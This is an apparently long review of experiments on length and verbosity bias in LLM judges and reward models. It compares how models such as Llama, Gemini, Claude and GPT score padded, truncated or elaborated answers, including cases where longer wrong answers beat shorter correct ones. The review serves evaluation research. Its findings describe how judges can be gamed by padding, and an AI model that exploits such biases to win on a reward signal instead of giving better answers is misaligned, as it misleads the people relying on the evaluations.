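Soumik used 50 questions, ten each on mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual knowledge and following instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-priced Google model, wrote a short answer to each question and then expanded it to nearly three times the length on average. The expanded version was supposed to add detail but no new facts, so the expected verdict is a tie.

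Another 25 pairs compare a comprehensive answer, averaging 485 words, with the same answer cut off at a sentence boundary after about 182 words. The longer answer is better in these pairs, so a good judge should choose it.

The two sets of pairs are more informative together than apart, because different kinds of judge should produce different combinations of results.

| Kind of judge | Signed bias score on expansions | Complete answer preferred to truncated one |
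|---|---|---|
| Length-seeking | Positive | Nearly always |
| Quality-sensitive | Zero or negative | Nearly always |
| Indifferent to length and quality | Zero | About half the time |
| Brevity-seeking | Negative | Almost never |

Soumik describes the first three kinds. The table also includes the brevity-seeking judge because a negative score on expansions could mean that a judge penalizes filler or length, and truncated answers help distinguish the two. Truncated answers can't distinguish a length-seeking judge from a quality-sensitive one, since both should choose the complete answer.

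The next table gives the results with Soumik's basic prompt. Its intervals are as wide as possible because they assume that the judges called no ties.

| Judge | Score on all 50 pairs | 95% interval | Lowest possible score on the 34 real expansions | Complete answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.19 to +0.69 | +0.18 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.15 to +0.65 | +0.12 | 100% |
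| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | −0.03 to +0.51 | −0.12 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −0.32 to +0.24 | −0.53 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | −0.40 to +0.16 | −0.65 | 100% |

All five judges nearly always chose the complete answer, so none of them is indifferent or simply prefers shorter answers. Llama chose it in 22 of 25 pairs (88%). The complete answer always came first, which could have raised these rates, but the same judges showed almost no position bias when Soumik gave them pairs of identical answers.

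Soumik concludes that Llama and the two Gemini models favour length regardless of content, while Claude and GPT-4o respond more to quality. The claim about Claude and GPT-4o is better supported than the claim about the other three, because the 16 failed expansions described earlier raised the scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 appear to have chosen the original in all 16. The fourth column shows the other three judges' scores on the 34 real expansions if they did the same; otherwise, their scores are higher.

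This adjustment takes the same 16 wins from each judge, so it keeps their order but shifts the point that counts as no preference. Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for longer text could then be chance, and Llama's could be nearly as small, while Claude's preference against the expansions becomes strong. Since Claude also chose the complete answer in every truncation pair, it seems to have rejected the expansions for their filler rather than their length.

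Formatting could also explain the differences between judges, because a model asked to expand an answer may add headings or bullet points. Soumik tested the preference for formatting separately, on pairs with the same content in plain prose and in markdown (codes for headings, lists and bold text). Claude's score in favour of markdown was +0.68, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's +0.76 and well above Llama's +0.40. If formatting explained the verdicts on expansions, Claude should have favoured them more than Llama did.

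A single model wrote all the filler in the experiment, and Soumik warns that the results may not carry over to wordiness in human writing. The judgments date from April to June 2025, so even the newest of these judges is well over a year old.

### Fifteen judges and an answer about the Moon

Xu and colleagues avoided failed rewrites by building the answers from parts. As in their paired experiment, each answer lists six statements about the Moon. The statements come from a bank of 12 true and 12 false ones. An answer's quality is its number of true statements minus its number of false ones, so an answer with five true and one false scores 4. Half of the answers also contain the empty clauses.

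Xu and colleagues assigned elaboration at random and redrew the assignment whenever its correlation with quality reached 0.12 in either direction, so a judge couldn't do well by using elaboration as a clue to accuracy.

Each pool contains 30 answers, five of them fully correct. The judge compared every pair in a pool in both orders, for 870 verdicts per pool. Each time, it had to say which answer was "more accurate and complete" by replying with a single letter, A or B. Xu and colleagues then fitted the model of a judge's choice described earlier.

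The table also gives each judge's recall, the share of the five fully correct answers that its verdicts put in the top five before any correction for elaboration.

| Judge | Pools | Length coefficient | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | +1.78 | 0.50 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 10 | +1.45 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3 | +1.32 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | +1.00 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | +0.98 | 0.56 |
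| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 3 | +0.63 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | +0.46 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 2 | +0.44 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | +0.38 | 1.00 |
| Phi-4 | 10 | +0.34 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | +0.22 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | +0.14 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | +0.05 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | −0.50 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 5 | −0.98 | 0.12 |

Thirteen of the fifteen coefficients are positive. The five largest belong to small or inexpensive models, and the effect also appears in the recall figures. Llama-3.1-8B put only half of the fully correct answers in its top five, because elaborated answers containing false statements took some of the places. Seven judges put all five fully correct answers in their top five in every pool. They might still prefer the more elaborate of two equally good answers, but not strongly enough to push a fully correct answer out of the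 top five.

Answer order affected some of the strongest judges more than elaboration did. The position term was +1.36 for Claude Opus 4.8 and +0.95 for GPT-5.1, both in favour of the answer shown first.

#### Why the coefficients support only relative comparison

These fifteen fits did not use the paired design, so the coefficients depend on the prior. With 30 answers, half of them elaborated, Xu and colleagues' formula for the coefficient estimate gives almost exactly the average apparent quality of the elaborated answers minus that of the terse ones.

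That difference is a fair measure of bias if the two groups are equally good, and the random assignment makes them roughly so. But a correlation just under 0.12 can remain in a single pool. Suppose that a judge's quality terms have a standard deviation of 2. The leftover imbalance could then move the coefficient by up to

$$\frac{0.12 \times 2}{0.5} = 0.48$$

in either direction, where 0.5 is the standard deviation of a variable that is 1 for half the answers and 0 for the rest. Over ten pools such errors mostly cancel. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had one pool each, because Xu and colleagues had capped their spending on them, and DeepSeek-V4-pro had two. A coefficient of +0.05 from one pool is compatible with a moderate preference for elaboration or a moderate dislike of it.

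The rows are only partly comparable when one judge has ten pools and another has one, although Xu and colleagues say they are comparable because the judges share the same pools, prior and measure of elaboration. The paper also gives Llama-3.1-8B a coefficient of +1.78 in the main results but +0.99 where it compares the Moon answers with a second set about Python programming, on which the judge scored +1.74. The difference of 0.79 between the first two values is larger than the gap between most neighbours in the table, so the ranking is reliable only in broad groups.

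Another reason not to read the coefficients as absolute is that they underpredict GPT-4o-mini's preference for elaboration. It chose the elaborated answer in 100% of equal-content pairs, but its fitted terms (+0.98 for elaboration and −0.84 for the first position) predict about 86% when that answer came second and only 53% when it came first. The prior shrinks all the fitted terms, which may explain part of the gap. The judge also had little else on which to base its choice in that direct test.

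The 100% result is therefore the clearest evidence in either experiment that a judge prefers an elaborated version of the same answer, though it covers only one judge.

### Where the two experiments agree

Llama models show the strongest preference for elaborated answers in both experiments, although Soumik used a 70-billion-parameter version and Xu and colleagues an 8-billion-parameter one. Claude models tend to show a weak preference. Sonnet 4 has the lowest score among Soumik's judges, and Haiku 4.5 has the lowest coefficient among the judges that Xu and colleagues consider competent. But Sonnet 4.6 has a coefficient of +0.46, higher than GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, so someone switching from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.6 can't assume that the newer judge will also score low.

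OpenAI's models differ as much from each other as from other companies' models. GPT-4o was neutral on Soumik's full set and was probably biased against the real expansions, while the cheaper GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborated answer every time in the direct test. A judge's model family is therefore a poor guide to whether it prefers elaboration unless its size or price tier is also known.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only judge in both experiments. Soumik classes it as length-seeking, with a score of +0.40, while Xu and colleagues class it as near-neutral, with a coefficient of +0.22. The failed expansions probably account for most of the difference, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's score was only about +0.12 on the 34 real expansions. If so, both experiments suggest a small preference for elaboration or none, though neither measures it precisely.

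Other differences between the experiments make a closer comparison unwise. Soumik let judges call a tie and required them to give their reasoning, while Xu and colleagues forced a choice and asked for one letter. Asking which answer was "more accurate and complete" could also have encouraged judges to reward text that sounded thorough. Adding a clause to each of six statements pads answers more uniformly than rewriting them in full, which may add useful explanation to one answer and filler to another.

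### Are stronger judges less biased?

Xu and colleagues describe the bias as "capability-dependent", strong in cheap judges and absent in frontier ones. Three of the four families with several models in their table fit this description. The coefficient falls from +1.32 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to +0.22 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from +0.98 for GPT-4o-mini to +0.14 for GPT-5.1, and from +1.00 for DeepSeek-chat to +0.44 for V4-pro. Hu and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern, with Llama 3 8B tolerating tripled answers far more than larger judges did.

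Xu and colleagues support their claim with a rank correlation of −0.84 between a judge's recall and the improvement in recall after correcting for elaboration, but this statistic doesn't measure what they claim. As they acknowledge, part of the correlation is automatic, because a judge with perfect recall can't improve.

Comparing recall directly with the coefficients in the table gives a more mixed answer. Across all fifteen judges the rank correlation is weak, at −0.35, but it is −0.78 using the coefficients' absolute values. The difference comes mainly from DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, by far the least competent judge, which strongly preferred the terse answers. Xu and colleagues leave it out of their correlation because it could barely tell true statements from false ones, which is reasonable for deciding when a correction is worth making. But it is useful for studying how capability relates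 to bias, because it suggests that weak judges are further from neutral without always preferring longer answers.

Recall is also a poor measure of capability. A judge that favours elaboration will put flawed but elaborated answers in its top five, which lowers its recall, so some of the correlation between low recall and high bias is circular. DeepSeek-chat's recall, for example, rose from 0.80 before the correction to 1.00 afterwards, the same as the frontier judges. It could evidently identify the fully correct answers but still favoured elaboration.

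Soumik provides a more independent measure, because the same five judges also evaluated 200 of LLMBar's human-labelled pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate (83.5%), followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (80.0%), Claude Sonnet 4 (74.0%), GPT-4o (73.4%) and Llama 3.3 70B (66.5%). Llama was the least accurate and had the highest length score, as the capability account predicts. But the two most accurate judges had the next highest length scores, and across all five judges there is almost no relation between accuracy and length score. Five judges are too few to rule out a general trend, but they show that measuring accuracy on one benchmark can't replace testing how a judge responds to length.

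#### Steadier verdicts or a weaker preference?

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model as judges. They used all 419 LLMBar pairs and added the same generic, harmless padding each time. Measured verbosity bias fell from 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model to roughly 0.13 for the MiniMax releases, which they describe as less biased but not unbiased.

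The drop is large, but the stronger judges may have given length as much weight as the weaker ones and kept their verdicts because they could better distinguish the answers by quality. A judge that can hardly tell which answer is better will change its verdict after almost any edit. The smallest Qwen3 model agreed with the human labels on only 46.3% of pairs, slightly worse than a coin toss. Reversing the order of the answers changed 32.0% of its verdicts, compared with 11.7% to 14.7% for the MiniMax releases.

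This distinction hardly matters on clear-cut pairs, where the stronger judge makes fewer mistakes either way. But when the answers are close in quality, as they often are when two leading models compete on a benchmark, steadiness gives little protection, and a small preference for elaboration can decide the result. Only pairs with equal content show whether that preference has shrunk, and the strongest judges have been tested on very few such pairs.

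The length bias measured in MiniMax M2.7 also depends on the test. The model had the lowest length correlation in the study by Norman and colleagues, but Yang and colleagues measured an effect when they added padding.

### Tests on newer judges

The most recent evidence suggests that some new judges have a different bias, not just a smaller one. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five language models released in 2026 (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B), along with GPT-4o and the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo for comparison.

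Lukassen and colleagues used questions and answers from CALM, the set of bias tests that Ye and colleagues published with their robustness rate. Each of the 500 mathematics and science questions has two correct answers of similar length, one clearer than the other. CALM pads only the less clear answer. This detects a judge that favors padding, because it will switch to that answer, but a judge that penalizes padding will keep choosing the clearer answer and appear perfectly robust. Lukassen and colleagues therefore ran the test again with the padding on the clearer answer, so that a bias against padding could make the judge switch to the less clear one.

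A judge counted as biased only if padding changed clearly more than 5% of its verdicts, beyond the share that changed when the same question was repeated. When the better answer was padded, all five 2026 judges met this standard. They had chosen the better answer in 94–98% of the original pairs, but some of them switched away from it once it was wordier. GPT-3.5 Turbo instead favored padded answers.

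The new judges may have been right to switch in some pairs. The better answer was better because it was clearer, and padding can make an answer less clear. Lukassen and colleagues did not have people judge the padded pairs, and they note that the rewriting model may have changed more than the intended property. The prompt also told the judges to ignore length, so some may have overcorrected and treated wordiness as a fault.

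Even so, the result weakens the idea that judges become neutral as they improve. Rankings from these judges could penalise a model for giving long explanations, and a test that padded only the worse answers would not detect this.

*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026) has the same limitation. It reports robustness rates, which don't show which length a judge prefers. The study ran CALM's original test on six judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Nemotron 3 Super and Gemma 4 26B. Three of the six were diffusion models, which refine a whole block of text at once instead of writing one token after another. Averaged over nine kinds of bias, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest robustness rate, 0.742. But it gave the same verdict only 80.7% of the time when nothing had changed, so most of its apparent sensitivity to bias was ordinary inconsistency.

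Not all recent judges dislike wordiness. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested five judges that can read both images and text, giving them an answer and a wordier version with the same meaning. Some strongly favoured the wordier version, and as a group the judges were more sensitive to wordiness than to answer order. Unlike the CALM test, this comparison uses two versions of the same answer, so it tests more directly whether judges reward elaboration. The finding is compatible with another experiment in which judges disliked padding if the added text or the judges differed.

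No equal-content comparison yet covers the newest models. The most recent models in Xu and colleagues' table include Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-pro, and they had to drop GPT-5.5 because they received only about 30% of its verdicts. Lukassen and colleagues used five newer judges, but the answers those judges compared already differed in clarity. None of these experiments includes GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

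## Can a longer wrong answer beat a shorter right one?

Pairs with equal content show which version a judge prefers, but not whether that preference is strong enough to outweigh a mistake. To test that, researchers compare answers that differ in both length and correctness.

In one example from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a reward model scored three one-sentence explanations of Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about a cat that is both alive and dead until someone looks. The correct sentence, which said that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", a different phenomenon, made the sentence wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66, so the longer wrong answer beat the shorter correct one.

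### Lengthening the wrong answer, then the right one

The general test uses many pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. The researcher lengthens the wrong answer in each pair and records how often the judge picks the right one, then repeats the test with the right answer lengthened instead. The table shows how often four invented judges would pick the right answer. The figures come from the earlier model of a judge's choice, with a length coefficient of 1.8 in one direction or the other for the two biased judges.

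| Judge | Equal lengths | Wrong answer longer | Right answer longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able, ignores length | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Weak, ignores length | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Able, favours longer text | 90% | 60% | 98% |
| Able, favours shorter text | 90% | 98% | 60% |

If a researcher lengthened only the wrong answers, the weak judge and the judge that favours longer text would both score 60%, so the researcher could not tell ignorance from bias. The judge that favours shorter text would score 98% and look better than the unbiased one. Only the accuracy gap, the difference between the last two columns, shows whether a judge favours longer or shorter text.

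Liu and colleagues' benchmark crosses length and correctness more fully. Each of its 1,327 prompts has a right and a wrong answer, both written in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Comparing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In three of them, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Skywork-Reward, a leading reward model at the time, scored the right answer higher in only 46.6% of these comparisons, slightly worse than guessing. Its average accuracy over all nine was 70.1%, so it must have averaged about 82% on the other six.

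That drop reflects more than length. In two of the three hard comparisons, only the wrong answer uses Markdown. The concise right answers also contain much less information, because GPT-4o made them by summarizing the detailed ones, which cut correct answers to the chat questions from an average of 351 tokens to 40. The results are best read as a measure of how far style in general can outweigh correctness. The benchmark is still in use, for example in *AdaJudge* (2026).

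### Planted errors and short correct answers

Wu and Aji (2023) ran an early version of this experiment in *Style Over Substance*. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in about 100 words and in about 50, with and without deliberate mistakes, and edited by hand the answers that did not follow the instructions. GPT-4, Claude-1 and human raters then compared the answers in both orders, and Wu and Aji converted the verdicts into Elo ratings.

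With GPT-4 as judge, 100-word answers with several minor factual errors had a rating of 1206, and correct 50-word answers had 1096. With that gap, the longer, flawed answer would win about 65% of the time. GPT-4 did respond to major errors, and 100-word answers with several of them had a rating of 861.

Halving the length of a correct 100-word answer lowered its GPT-4 rating by 386 points, while adding several minor errors lowered it by 276. The drops in the expert human ratings were about equal, at 133 and 138 points. GPT-4 therefore put more weight on length relative to minor errors than the experts did, though the experts judged only 200 comparisons.

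GPT-4 wrote the short answers separately, so they probably contained fewer suggestions as well as fewer words. In answers to a question about dealing with stress, a typical minor error was advising ten hours of sleep. A reader might reasonably prefer a full answer with that error to a correct one half as long, especially when the prompt asks for "level of detail", as Wu and Aji's did.

### Padding the less clear answer

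Ye and colleagues kept the content closer to constant in CALM's length test. The test pads the less clear of two answers, so it mostly sets length against clarity rather than correctness. Its 500 questions include 150 school maths problems from GSM8K, 150 harder problems from MATH, and 200 questions from ScienceQA. GPT-4 Turbo wrote both answers to each question and padded the less clear one, under instructions not to go beyond the scope of the original.

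The table gives each judge's robustness rate (the share of verdicts that stayed the same after the lengthening) and its consistency rate when nothing changed. The last column is the difference, in percentage points.

| Judge | Robustness rate | Consistency rate | Extra changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.977 | 0.998 | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.952 | 0.999 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.915 | 0.990 | 7.5 |
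| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.900 | 0.998 | 9.8 |
| GLM-4 | 0.887 | 0.970 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2-72B | 0.884 | 0.994 | 11.0 |

A longer, worse answer could therefore reverse the verdict, but it rarely did. With 500 pairs, GPT-4o's lead over the bottom four judges is too large to be due to chance, but the differences among those four could be.

These rates may understate how much well-written padding could achieve. In the example that Ye and colleagues print, a plain calculation of a dot product became a chatty one that begins "First, let's look at the top numbers, ya know?" A judge might reject that answer for its tone even if it generally favours longer text. However, some of the changes may be unrelated to length. Five human evaluators checked the edits and found that all of them made the answer longer, but only 92.8% were free of other, unintended biases, and the remaining 7.2% is about as large as the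 effect under study.

The judges also became less robust as Ye and colleagues made the padded answer longer relative to the original, so the figures in the table depend on how much text GPT-4 Turbo added. The test also can't detect a bias against padding, which Lukassen and colleagues found in newer judges by padding the clearer answer instead.

### Reward models that penalize a longer correct solution

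Fein and colleagues found the same reversal in reward models. They paired a wrong solution to each GSM8K problem with a right one that was either concise or nearly three times as long. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote all the solutions. The table shows how often each reward model scored the right solution higher. Guessing would yield 50%.

| Reward model | Right solution concise | Right solution verbose | Change |
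|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa, released in 2023, could not distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones of similar length. Its 83.7% accuracy when the correct solution was verbose came from the extra text, and would presumably fall to about 16% if the wrong solution were the verbose one. The four newer models could distinguish them, but often ranked a longer correct solution below a shorter wrong one. AllenAI-Llama-8B did so in 44% of pairs.

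Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to overcorrection, because the developers of the newer models had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers. The experiment is consistent with that explanation but doesn't test it, since it doesn't compare models trained with and without the curation. It also has no condition in which the wrong solution is the longer one. If the newer models also penalize length in wrong solutions, they would be very good at rejecting wrong solutions that have been padded.

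#### Removing the length direction

Fein and colleagues then tried to correct the bias inside the models. A reward model first turns an answer into a long list of numbers, the vector $h$, and then turns that vector into a score. They averaged the vectors of the verbose right solutions, subtracted the average for the concise ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction $p$ that separates verbose from concise text. The correction removes whatever part of an answer's vector lies along that direction:

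$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p^{\top}h)\,p$$

For example, if the vector is (3, 4) and the length direction is (1, 0), the corrected vector is (0, 4). The reward model calculates its score from the corrected vector as usual.

| Reward model | Concise, corrected | Verbose, corrected | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 45.8% | 46.6% | +0.8 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.3% | 69.8% | −5.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 78.9% | 75.9% | −3.0 |
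| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.5% | 81.4% | −3.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.9% | 75.5% | −6.4 |

The correction closed most of the gap for every model except Skywork-Llama-8B, where the improvement was too small to be significant. DeBERTa's apparent skill disappeared completely, which confirms that the model had been rewarding something the verbose rewrites had in common.

The correction also makes it less likely that the newer models were penalizing mistakes introduced by the rewriting. Such mistakes would differ between solutions, so removing a single average direction should do little to hide them. Since AllenAI-Llama-8B recovered from 56.2% to 75.5%, most of its penalty must have come from a feature that the rewrites shared, possibly length or the rewriting model's verbose style.

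In a more realistic test, each reward model had to choose the best of 64 solutions to new GSM8K problems. The correction raised average accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%. Ordinary solutions to the same problem differ much less in length than Fein and colleagues' test pairs, so a large bias on those pairs can have a small effect in practice.

### When the worse answer is usually longer

LLMBar, the human-labeled benchmark that Xu and colleagues used, contrasts appearance with correctness without editing any answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) introduced the benchmark. In its Neighbor pairs, a weaker model answers the instruction, and a stronger model answers a similar but different one. The second answer tends to be more polished, but it responds to the wrong request.

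People labelled the longer answer as better in 13% of the Neighbor pairs, while GPT-4o-mini chose it in 40%. Xu and colleagues conclude that the judge is "genuinely length-biased" on these pairs. But the wrong answer in these pairs is usually the longer one, so a judge that makes many mistakes will pick many long answers, whatever causes the mistakes.

Their figure for the judge's agreement with the labels, 58%, makes it possible to check. Let $a$ be the judge's accuracy when the longer answer is better and $b$ its accuracy when the shorter one is. Then

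$$0.13a + 0.87(1-b) = 0.40, \qquad 0.13a + 0.87b = 0.58$$

which gives $a \approx 0.42$ and $b \approx 0.60$. GPT-4o-mini was apparently more accurate when the shorter answer was better, the opposite of what a preference for length would produce. A judge that erred at random in 42% of pairs would have chosen the longer answer 44% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o-mini did.

This calculation assumes that both percentages come from the same verdicts. The estimate of $a$ uses fewer than 55 pairs, so it is too imprecise to show a bias towards short answers. Still, the calculation makes the contrast between 40% and 13% poor evidence of a bias towards long ones. GPT-4o-mini strongly prefers an elaborated version of the same content, but on the Neighbor pairs something else, perhaps the polish of the stronger model's writing, may have caused its errors.

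Xu and colleagues fitted a correction for length and formatting to the human labels, and it raised agreement on the Neighbor pairs to 86%. This result is also less impressive, because a rule that ignored the judge and always chose the shorter answer would score about 87%.

### Short right answers and long wrong reasoning

The largest gaps come from questions about images. In *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) collected short and long reasoning from several models and paired right answers with wrong ones. Their percentages imply 325 pairs in which the short reasoning is right and 325 in which the long reasoning is right. In another 960 pairs, the right answer is only a line such as "Final Answer: X" and the wrong one is a full chain of reasoning.

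| Judge | Short reasoning right | Long reasoning right | Gap | Bare answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 33.5% | 79.4% | +45.8 | 4.4% |
| GPT-5, no thinking | 42.2% | 76.9% | +34.8 | 9.1% |
| GPT-5, thinking | 47.4% | 72.0% | +24.6 | 20.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.2% | 74.5% | +13.2 | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 52.6% | −8.0 | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −13.2 | 2.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 76.9% | 40.3% | −36.6 | 3.5% |

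GPT-4.1 chose long wrong reasoning over short right reasoning in two thirds of pairs, even though the prompt told judges to prioritize the correctness of the final answer and not to prefer longer reasoning by default. The Qwen models showed the opposite tendency, and GPT-4o's gap is barely larger than chance would produce. However, the long and short texts are separate attempts, and the two columns use different pairs, so part of each gap could reflect the questions or the models that wrote the reasoning.

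The bare answers did badly with every judge in the table, including those that favour shorter reasoning, so length can't be the main cause. Judges may mark down an answer that comes without reasoning. They may also have been unable to identify the right answer, because Chen and colleagues built these pairs from questions that all the models supplying the reasoning had failed. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among those models, so as judges they faced questions they had already got wrong. Pairing a bare right answer with a bare wrong one would show how much of the failure comes from being unable to identify the right answer.

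In one experiment, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B on public preference data. The trained judge was right in 97.9% of pairs when the short reasoning was right, but in only 6.5% when the long reasoning was right. It had learned to pick the shorter reasoning almost regardless of content, which a test with only one of these two kinds of pairs would have missed. However, it rejected the bare right answer in 95% of pairs, so it did not simply choose the answer with fewer words.

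*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* offers better evidence that judges can prefer a fuller wrong answer even when they can produce the right one themselves. In one example, the question asks for the name of a park in a photograph. One answer correctly states that the name isn't visible, while the other gives an invented name, supposedly written on a bench. The judge picked the invented name. When the same model was asked the question directly, it answered that the image doesn't show the name.

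The pattern held across a benchmark in which people preferred the less informative answer in 32% of pairs. GPT-4o's overall accuracy was 66.5%. Given the 59-point gap reported earlier, this means it was right about 85% of the time when the more informative answer was better and about 26% of the time when it was worse. Most of that gap remained when the answers were equally long.

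## Is the effect larger when the judge compares two answers than when it scores one?

The effect is probably larger when the judge compares two answers, though no experiment has yet shown this for length alone in written answers. Two studies gave the same judges the same edited material in both formats, and in both, direct comparisons revealed preferences that were mostly absent from the separate scores. But one study changed vocabulary and sentence structure along with length, and the other used speech.

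### Why the format might matter

Direct comparison makes a difference in length easy to notice. A 60-word answer can look thin beside a 180-word one, but a judge that scores the short answer alone doesn't see the longer one. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) compare this to a job interview, where an interviewer choosing between two engineers may favour the more fluent speaker even if the other has better technical skills.

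Jeong and colleagues tested both formats on LLMBar's 319 adversarial pairs, in which the worse answer looks better on the surface. GPT-4o-mini identified the better answer in 78% of pairs when it scored the answers separately, but in only 68% when it compared them. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 88% to 86%. The researchers also read 100 explanations that judges gave before choosing the wrong answer in a comparison. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described that answer's faults but gave them too little weight.

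Comparison did better on ordinary MT-Bench pairs, where GPT-4o matched the human verdict 69% of the time when comparing and 52% when scoring. Part of this reversal may come from how Jeong and colleagues calculated the scores. For LLMBar they averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each, which makes exact ties rare. For MT-Bench they used the score the judge returned, and a tie can't match a human's choice of a winner. Neither the LLMBar pairs nor the MT-Bench pairs isolate the effect of length.

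A coarse scale can also hide a small preference. If a judge would rate a short answer 7.1 and its padded version 7.3, but must give a whole number, both get 7. When the same judge has to choose, it can pick the padded version every time.

Ties like this are common even on fine scales. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100. In 3,662 of 7,000 pairs, it gave both answers the same score although one was better by a reference standard. When GPT-5 compared those tied answers directly, it named a winner 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases. *PersEvalBench* (2026), which tests whether judges can tell good from bad use of a user's history, found ties in 35.9% of pairs on a scale of 1 to 5. These tests did not vary length, but if scoring can miss a real difference in quality, it can also miss a judge's preference for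 length.

A judge asked to compare two answers can also pick a winner when it would score them almost equally. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the average gap between two answers' scores was 0.19 points on a ten-point scale for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, and neither judge scored one set of answers significantly higher. Both still picked winners, and often changed their pick when asked again. Random choices like these would cancel out in a signed bias score, so they wouldn't create a length bias by themselves.

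Comparison could therefore show a larger effect for two reasons. It could lead the judge to give length more weight, or it could make visible a weight that was already there but didn't show in the scores. In the second case, the judge would be just as biased when scoring answers separately, but the scores would be a less sensitive measure of that bias.

### Wordy rewrites in both formats

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, gave judges the same rewritten answers in both formats. They tested three "distractors", features that should not affect the verdict: assertiveness, sycophancy and prolixity. They define prolixity as greater verbosity and more complex vocabulary, so wordiness is only part of one distractor.

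The judges were a small and a large model from each of two open-weight families, Llama and Qwen2.5. When comparing two answers, the judge could choose either one or a tie, and Tripathi and colleagues combined its verdicts from both orders of presentation. When scoring, it rated each answer from 1 to 7. The printed prompts for both formats include an instruction to ignore length.

The main test used 80 questions from MT-Bench, with answers from six models. Tripathi and colleagues first recorded which of two answers the judge preferred, then had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the losing answer and asked the judge again. The table shows how often the judge then preferred the prolix rewrite.

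| Judge | Scored separately | Compared directly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.0% | 31.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.0% | 39.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.0% | 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.0% | 35.2% |
| Average | 9.25% | 35.2% |

The paper's main figures, 9% for scoring and 35% for comparison, combine all three distractors, but the results for prolixity alone are nearly identical. Every judge changed its verdict at least three times as often when comparing two answers as when scoring one, and the larger models were no more resistant than the small ones.

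It's much less clear that length caused these changes. The prompt for the prolix rewrite specifies dense language, technical terms and intricate sentences, but not more words. In one printed example, the prolix rewrite expands a 12-word sentence about bus passengers to 20 words and adds the phrase "initial embarkation". The assertive version still has 12 words, while the sycophantic version has 43. Yet across the dataset, the assertive, prolix and sycophantic rewrites changed 35.5%, 35.2% and 34.9% of comparisons. If the lengths in the example are at all typical, extra length made little difference.

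The three rewrites may have worked for a shared reason, such as the polish that o3-mini gives to any text. A rewrite with no instruction to change the style would have tested this, but Tripathi and colleagues do not report one. Their result is good evidence that judges respond more to rewriting when they compare answers, and weaker evidence that they respond more to length. Like CALM's original test, their test also can't detect a judge that penalizes wordiness, because only losing answers were rewritten.

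#### When a tie is the right verdict

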